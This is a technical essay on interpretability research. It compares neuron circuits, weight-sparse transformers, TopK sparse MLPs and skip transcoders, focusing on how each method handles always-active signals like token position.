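Arora and colleagues challenge the assumption that circuits need learned latents. They traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough. Keeping those neurons and ablating the rest preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller. Earlier work had made neurons look worse by using each MLP's outputs, after the last weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. A graph of neurons also needs no error nodes, because the neurons are part of the model itself.

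If 200 neurons really are enough, the MLPs have little room for a large always-active core. So it matters that the researchers measured this sparsity against a contrast, in up to three ways. In the main experiment, they scored each neuron by its difference between the singular and plural prompts, measured success by the difference between the two verb forms, and set the neurons outside the circuit to their average values, which still supply any constant that later layers need.

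They relaxed two of these three choices. In one version, they scored neurons on single prompts by comparing each neuron's value with zero, so a neuron with the same value for singular and plural subjects could enter the circuit. In another, they also set the neurons outside the circuit to zero. Among the model's own representations, MLP neurons still gave the smallest circuits in both versions, so the comparison doesn't depend on those two choices.

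The measure of success was always the difference between the model's scores for two verb forms, such as "is" and "are". A neuron that raises both scores equally doesn't change this difference, even if the model would predict a comma without that neuron. Only MLP neurons were candidates for the circuit, so the attention heads also kept running. The experiment therefore shows that a few neurons determine the choice between two verb forms, but not that they produce the whole prediction.

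Another of their experiments comes closer to avoiding a contrast. They asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the combined score of its five most likely next tokens. They kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of that total, then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group did not change its top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron was usually enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

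The 0.5% threshold has the same effect as pruning. A thousand neurons that each contribute 0.1% would all fall below it, even if together they accounted for the whole output. The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand. They tested the groups they had picked but did not test whether the 257 neurons could produce the answer alone. Researchers could find out how much constant computation these circuits leave out by ablating everything outside them, including attention heads, and measuring the model's loss over its whole vocabulary.

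## Training models to be sparse: what each pressure permits and costs

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for sparse structure in models that weren't trained to be sparse. They can instead train for sparsity, either in the language model itself or in a replacement for parts of it. This could work better for always-active signals, because a model can be sparse without its units being rarely active.

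### What the limit applies to

A forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes three kinds of sparsity. Activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally. Weight sparsity means most of the model's weights are zero. Circuit sparsity means most features are not connected to one another.

None of these pressures forbids an always-active unit, but they penalize it differently. Under TopK, the unit takes up one slot on every token, and a frequency penalty like the one Smith and colleagues tested would penalize it further for firing so often. A limit on weights or connections doesn't depend on firing rate, so a unit with three connections counts the same whether it fires on every token or on one in a million.

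Suppose later units need to know a token's position. The model could store position in one unit that is always active, or in 50 units that each cover 2% of positions. If every reader needs the whole signal, the costs are:

| How the model stores position | Units active per token | Connections to 3 readers | Connections to 300 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, active on every token | 1 | 3 | 300 |
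| Fifty units, each active on 2% of tokens | 1 | 150 | 15,000 |

As we calculated earlier, an ordinary limit on active units treats the two rows alike, and a frequency penalty favours the 50 units. A limit on connections strongly favours the single unit. It therefore discourages the splitting that makes position hard to find in SAEs, but it also penalises a signal that many components read.

The number of weights in a transformer differs from the number of connections between units because units communicate through the residual stream. If ten units jointly write position to one channel (a single coordinate of the residual stream) and 300 units read it, this takes 310 weights, whereas connecting each writer directly to each reader would take 3,000.

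Weight sparsity can still encourage a model to mix signals in the same channel. Suppose 300 components read a position signal and already get their content from 20 other channels. Giving position its own channel takes 301 weights, one to write it and 300 to read it. Adding position to the 20 content channels takes only 20, because the components can read it through their existing weights. This works only if all the components reading a channel need position in the same proportion to its content. With three components reading three different channels, a separate position channel takes four weights and mixing takes three, so mixing saves only one. By this calculation, the signals that most of the model uses are the most likely to be mixed with others.

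### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

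The limit applies to each matrix as a whole, so a few channels can have many more readers than the others. At this level of sparsity, a matrix connecting 2,048 channels to 8,192 neurons would keep about 16,800 weights. A position channel with 300 readers would use 1.8% of those weights.

The models also have a mild limit on activations. Wherever a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, and at several points inside the component, AbsTopK keeps the quarter of the values furthest from zero. With 2,048 channels, it keeps 512. The 12 always-active signals from our TopK example would take up 2.3% of these, compared with 19% in an SAE with $k=64$. The residual stream has no limit, so a signal that one component doesn't read is still available to later ones.

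To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues trained a mask that keeps or removes each node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads or writes one residual channel. They set each removed node to its mean value on the training data and penalised the number of nodes kept. Each of the 20 tasks was a choice between two answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quote. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights connecting its nodes.

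Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model with the same pretraining loss (the average prediction error on ordinary training text). Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

Mean ablation lets these circuits omit constant offsets, but they have to include any varying signal the task depends on, even if that signal has the same value for both answers. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred mean ablation to swapping values between paired prompts, which in one task would have missed the part of the circuit that copies a variable's name.

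The circuit traced for the quote task has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early MLP detects the opening quote and its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Attention heads determine where to attend by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. This head's query is nearly constant. Fixing it at a constant value throughout the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The constant therefore avoids about 82% of the loss increase from zeroing this always-active unit.

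Some units also seem to track position. On informal inspection, Gao and colleagues found attention key channels whose values grow steadily through the text, which makes heads attend more to recent tokens. This signal varies but is present throughout the text, and it is visible in a single channel without training an SAE. They did not count such channels or test how many other units read them.

### The loss of capability, and why width helps

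Reducing the number of nonzero weights while keeping the total number fixed makes circuits smaller but raises pretraining loss. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability. Much of this difference comes from hardware, because today's chips multiply dense blocks of numbers quickly but handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to be as capable as the best dense ones.

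Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it more capable and its circuits smaller. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with 10,000 nonzero weights has an average of ten per row. A 10,000 by 10,000 matrix with the same number has an average of one per row and 100 times as many places to put them. The larger model can therefore represent more patterns of connections, while each unit has fewer connections to explain on average.

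Width should also help always-active signals, because an extra channel needs no nonzero weights until a unit writes to it or reads from it. Our earlier capacity estimate favoured giving frequent signals their own dimensions, and a wider model has more of them. But Gao and colleagues measured the improvement from width only on their 20 tasks, so its effect on always-active signals is our inference.

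### Bridges to a dense model

The same team also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, one before each attention or MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back, like an SAE whose latents are the channels of another working model.

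The sparse model could match the dense model's activations while computing them differently, so training also runs hybrid models. Each hybrid starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other, and training penalises differences between its predictions and the dense model's. Eight blocks can be assigned to the two models in 256 ways, but training uses only hybrids that switch once.

In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and transferred the change through a bridge to a dense four-layer model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that bridges can locate some of the dense model's variables, but both variables apply only to particular kinds of code. Testing position or confidence would show whether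 bridges also work for signals that are relevant everywhere.

### Small circuits can omit important dense nodes

A replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), trained two-layer models on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. But pruning could find a circuit even for a task the model had never learned. In that task, the right answer was "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. A circuit of about 30 nodes answered correctly more than 95% of the time. A small circuit may therefore perform well because of which nodes were removed.

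The replication also removed nodes individually and checked whether the most important ones were in the circuit. Many were missing, and these often had dense activations with no obvious meaning. The author suspects that they keep activations within their normal range, much as a constant bias would. But at least some of them must carry a varying signal, because they mattered under mean ablation as well as zero ablation, and replacing a constant with its mean changes nothing.

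Normalisation makes these omissions easier. Pruning removes much of the residual stream, so the final normalisation step amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can determine the answer. When the author held the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss. These findings are a problem for the pruning method, but they don't show that weight-sparse training itself fails. The replication used zero ablation for most tests because it gave smaller circuits, whereas the OpenAI team used mean ablation.

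### Exactly K active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit activations instead of weights. They trained five-layer models on short children's stories and applied TopK to the neurons in each MLP. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and keeps eight of them active on each token. They put no sparsity limit on the attention heads.

An always-active neuron would use one of its layer's eight slots. The firing rates in a layer can sum to at most eight, so fewer than 80 neurons could exceed the 10% threshold that Sun and colleagues use for dense latents. The MLP formula also has no bias, so even a constant offset in its output would need a slot. These limits create pressure during training to move always-active computation into the attention heads, where it uses no slots.

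This design needs many more neurons. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer reached the same loss, so the sparse model needed eight times as many. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise a smaller cost. They fitted the loss of 35 models with different widths and limits as

$$\mathcal{L}(M,K) = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, the width of the residual stream. By this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. That covers only the step from one sparse model to a sparser one. The comparison with the dense model gives the full price of sparsity at this scale.

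The sparse model's neurons were much easier to describe. A language model's descriptions of 100 random neurons predicted which texts would activate them with 87% accuracy for the sparse model, 61% for the dense model with the same loss and 67% for a dense model of the same width, where guessing would give 50%. We can learn little about always-active neurons from this test, because at most 40 of the sparse model's 40,960 neurons can be always active, and a random sample of 100 would probably include none of them. The method also can't be used on an always-active neuron, because it needs texts on which the neuron is inactive.

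The circuit results are more informative. For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of no more than 50 neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability the model assigned to its predicted word, and the typical circuit had 12. The test zeroed all other neurons and measured a word's probability against the whole vocabulary, so it avoids two of the contrasts that could hide constant computation in the work by Arora and colleagues. If the prediction depended on a large core of always-active neurons, 12 neurons should not have been enough to preserve it.

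But the attention heads kept running, and normalisation could amplify the remaining neurons as it did in the replication. In one case, keeping only three neurons preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing those three still left about 90%. Other neurons or the attention heads must have been able to produce the same prediction.

The model can also be used to test SAEs, because each MLP output is a sum of eight known directions. Given the right dictionary size and $k$, an SAE's closest latents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the true directions, while a transcoder reached 0.71. A sparse code can therefore be the correct description and still be hard for an SAE to find. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models, so other researchers could check how many neurons fire on nearly every token and whether either method recovers them.

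### Transcoders with few connections

The dictionary, instead of the model, can also be trained to have sparse circuits. In an early-stage experiment on Pythia-70M, one researcher trained cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs so that each latent depended on a limited set of earlier latents. Training selected which connections to keep, with a penalty on each one, and the resulting set is the same for every input.

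This replacement model takes its attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model, so some always-active computation remains outside the replacement. It also lets every latent read the initial embeddings without limit. In a model like GPT-2, which adds position to the embeddings, position could therefore reach every latent without using up any connections.

Reconstruction improved as latents were allowed more connections. In a run where the typical latent had about 100 connections, many of the latents and connections examined made sense, but a large share of latents never fired. Standard dictionaries trained the same way also had many latents that never fired, so the experiment is weak evidence about what sparse connections can achieve.

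The dictionaries sometimes lacked a latent for the direction the computation used. Suppose a later latent responds whenever a text mentions an animal. If the dictionary has separate latents for elephants, lizards and cats, the later latent may need hundreds of connections instead of one connection to a single "animal" latent. Splitting position across 50 latents causes the same problem, because a later latent limited to 100 connections would use half of them to recover position. The penalty on connections favours the general latent, but activation sparsity still favours the specific ones.

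Adding the general latent doesn't fully solve the problem. Some later computations may need "animal" and others "elephant". If both latents contain the general direction and both fire, the reconstruction includes it twice.

A graph can also have simple connections because it has replaced the model's computation with a different one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this with a toy model whose logical operations are known. The paper's cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step calculations. This sum matched the toy model's behaviour but not its mechanism.

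### Giving dense computation its own path

Designers can also exempt some computation from the sparsity limit. The OpenAI models contain a dense table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, this table has about 4.2 million entries, more than four times the 0.9 million nonzero weights in the sparsest of these models. The table runs on every token, but each entry has a simple meaning, and the sparse weights don't need to store common word pairs.

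Gao and colleagues tried similar exemptions for position and attention sinks. Some early models had separate position channels that components could read but not write to, which made activations inside the attention heads sparser and improved interpretability. In other models, each head had a learned number that let its attention weights sum to less than one, so it didn't have to put spare attention on a token. This gave cleaner attention circuits with little effect on the loss.

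Skip transcoders make a much broader exemption. They add a direct linear path from an MLP's input $x$ to its predicted output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x .$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no sparsity limit. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, found that adding this skip path improved the trade-off between the interpretability of the latents and damage to the model's predictions. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* adopts the design to capture the linear part of an MLP's behaviour.

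A skip path can carry a signal on every token without using a latent, but only if the MLP's output depends linearly on that signal. In our 100-token example, position relative to its average runs from −49.5 to +49.5. If the MLP writes a tenth of that value to its output, the skip path can reproduce that output exactly. If the MLP instead writes the distance from the middle of the text, the best linear prediction from position is a constant, so the variation would still need latents.

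One objection to dense paths is that they hide whatever the dictionary failed to explain. This is less of a problem for the position channels, whose contents designers know, and the token table, whose entries researchers can read directly. The objection is stronger for $W_{\text{skip}}$, because training determines what passes through it. Suppose a rare feature has a strength of 10 when present, and the MLP responds by adding 2 along some output direction. The skip path can multiply the feature by 0.2 and reproduce the whole response without activating a latent. Because using the skip path doesn't count against sparsity, it can take over rare features as well as always-active ones.

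A skip path is less opaque than an error node because it applies the same matrix to every input, so researchers can calculate how much an earlier latent contributes through it. If $d_i$ is that latent's decoder direction and $e_j$ is the encoder direction of a later latent, the contribution per unit of activation is $(W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i)\cdot e_j$. A path through an attribution graph can therefore continue through the skip, whereas it ends at an error node. But what passes through the skip is hard to interpret. For GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{skip}}$ would have 589,824 entries per layer, and features in superposition would interfere with one another as they passed through.

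Restricting the path would make it easier to examine. A matrix limited to 12 independent directions would need only 18,432 numbers. The PC1 bypass that Delisle and Tan tested is even narrower, with a single direction chosen in advance. However, a narrow path trained to reduce reconstruction error would favour high-variance signals, which are not necessarily always active or important.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes transcoders with and without skip connections for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, and comparing them would directly test what the skip path takes over. If the path mainly carries always-active signals, adding it should remove dense latents and leave most rare ones in place. The existing evidence is discouraging, because Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found no improvement in feature density or absorption. They left the analysis of the skip matrix to future work, so the objection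 remains unresolved.

### Choosing how to train

The best-measured case for loosening the limit on activations comes from the OpenAI models. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Weight sparsity also let more units be active at once before they began to respond to unrelated things. A designer who limits weights can therefore limit activations less strictly, at least in small models of Python code.

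We infer that this would give always-active signals their own units. The measurements cover only circuit size, prediction loss and the interpretability of mostly rare units, and our calculations ignore how easily training finds the optimal arrangement. Weight sparsity may also affect firing rates indirectly, since Gao and colleagues found that it concentrated the residual stream's activity in fewer large values. A weak signal spread evenly over all tokens might therefore not get its own unit, even without a direct penalty on firing.

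A controlled experiment could separate these effects by training models on a task that requires position, while varying the limits on weights and activations and the number of later computations that need position. Researchers could check whether position keeps its own channel as that number grows from three to 300, or spreads into the channels for content. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* suggests a suitable way to examine the result, since it tries to explain individual weights across all the training data. Unlike a circuit found by comparing two prompts, such an explanation could include a weight that does the same job on every input.
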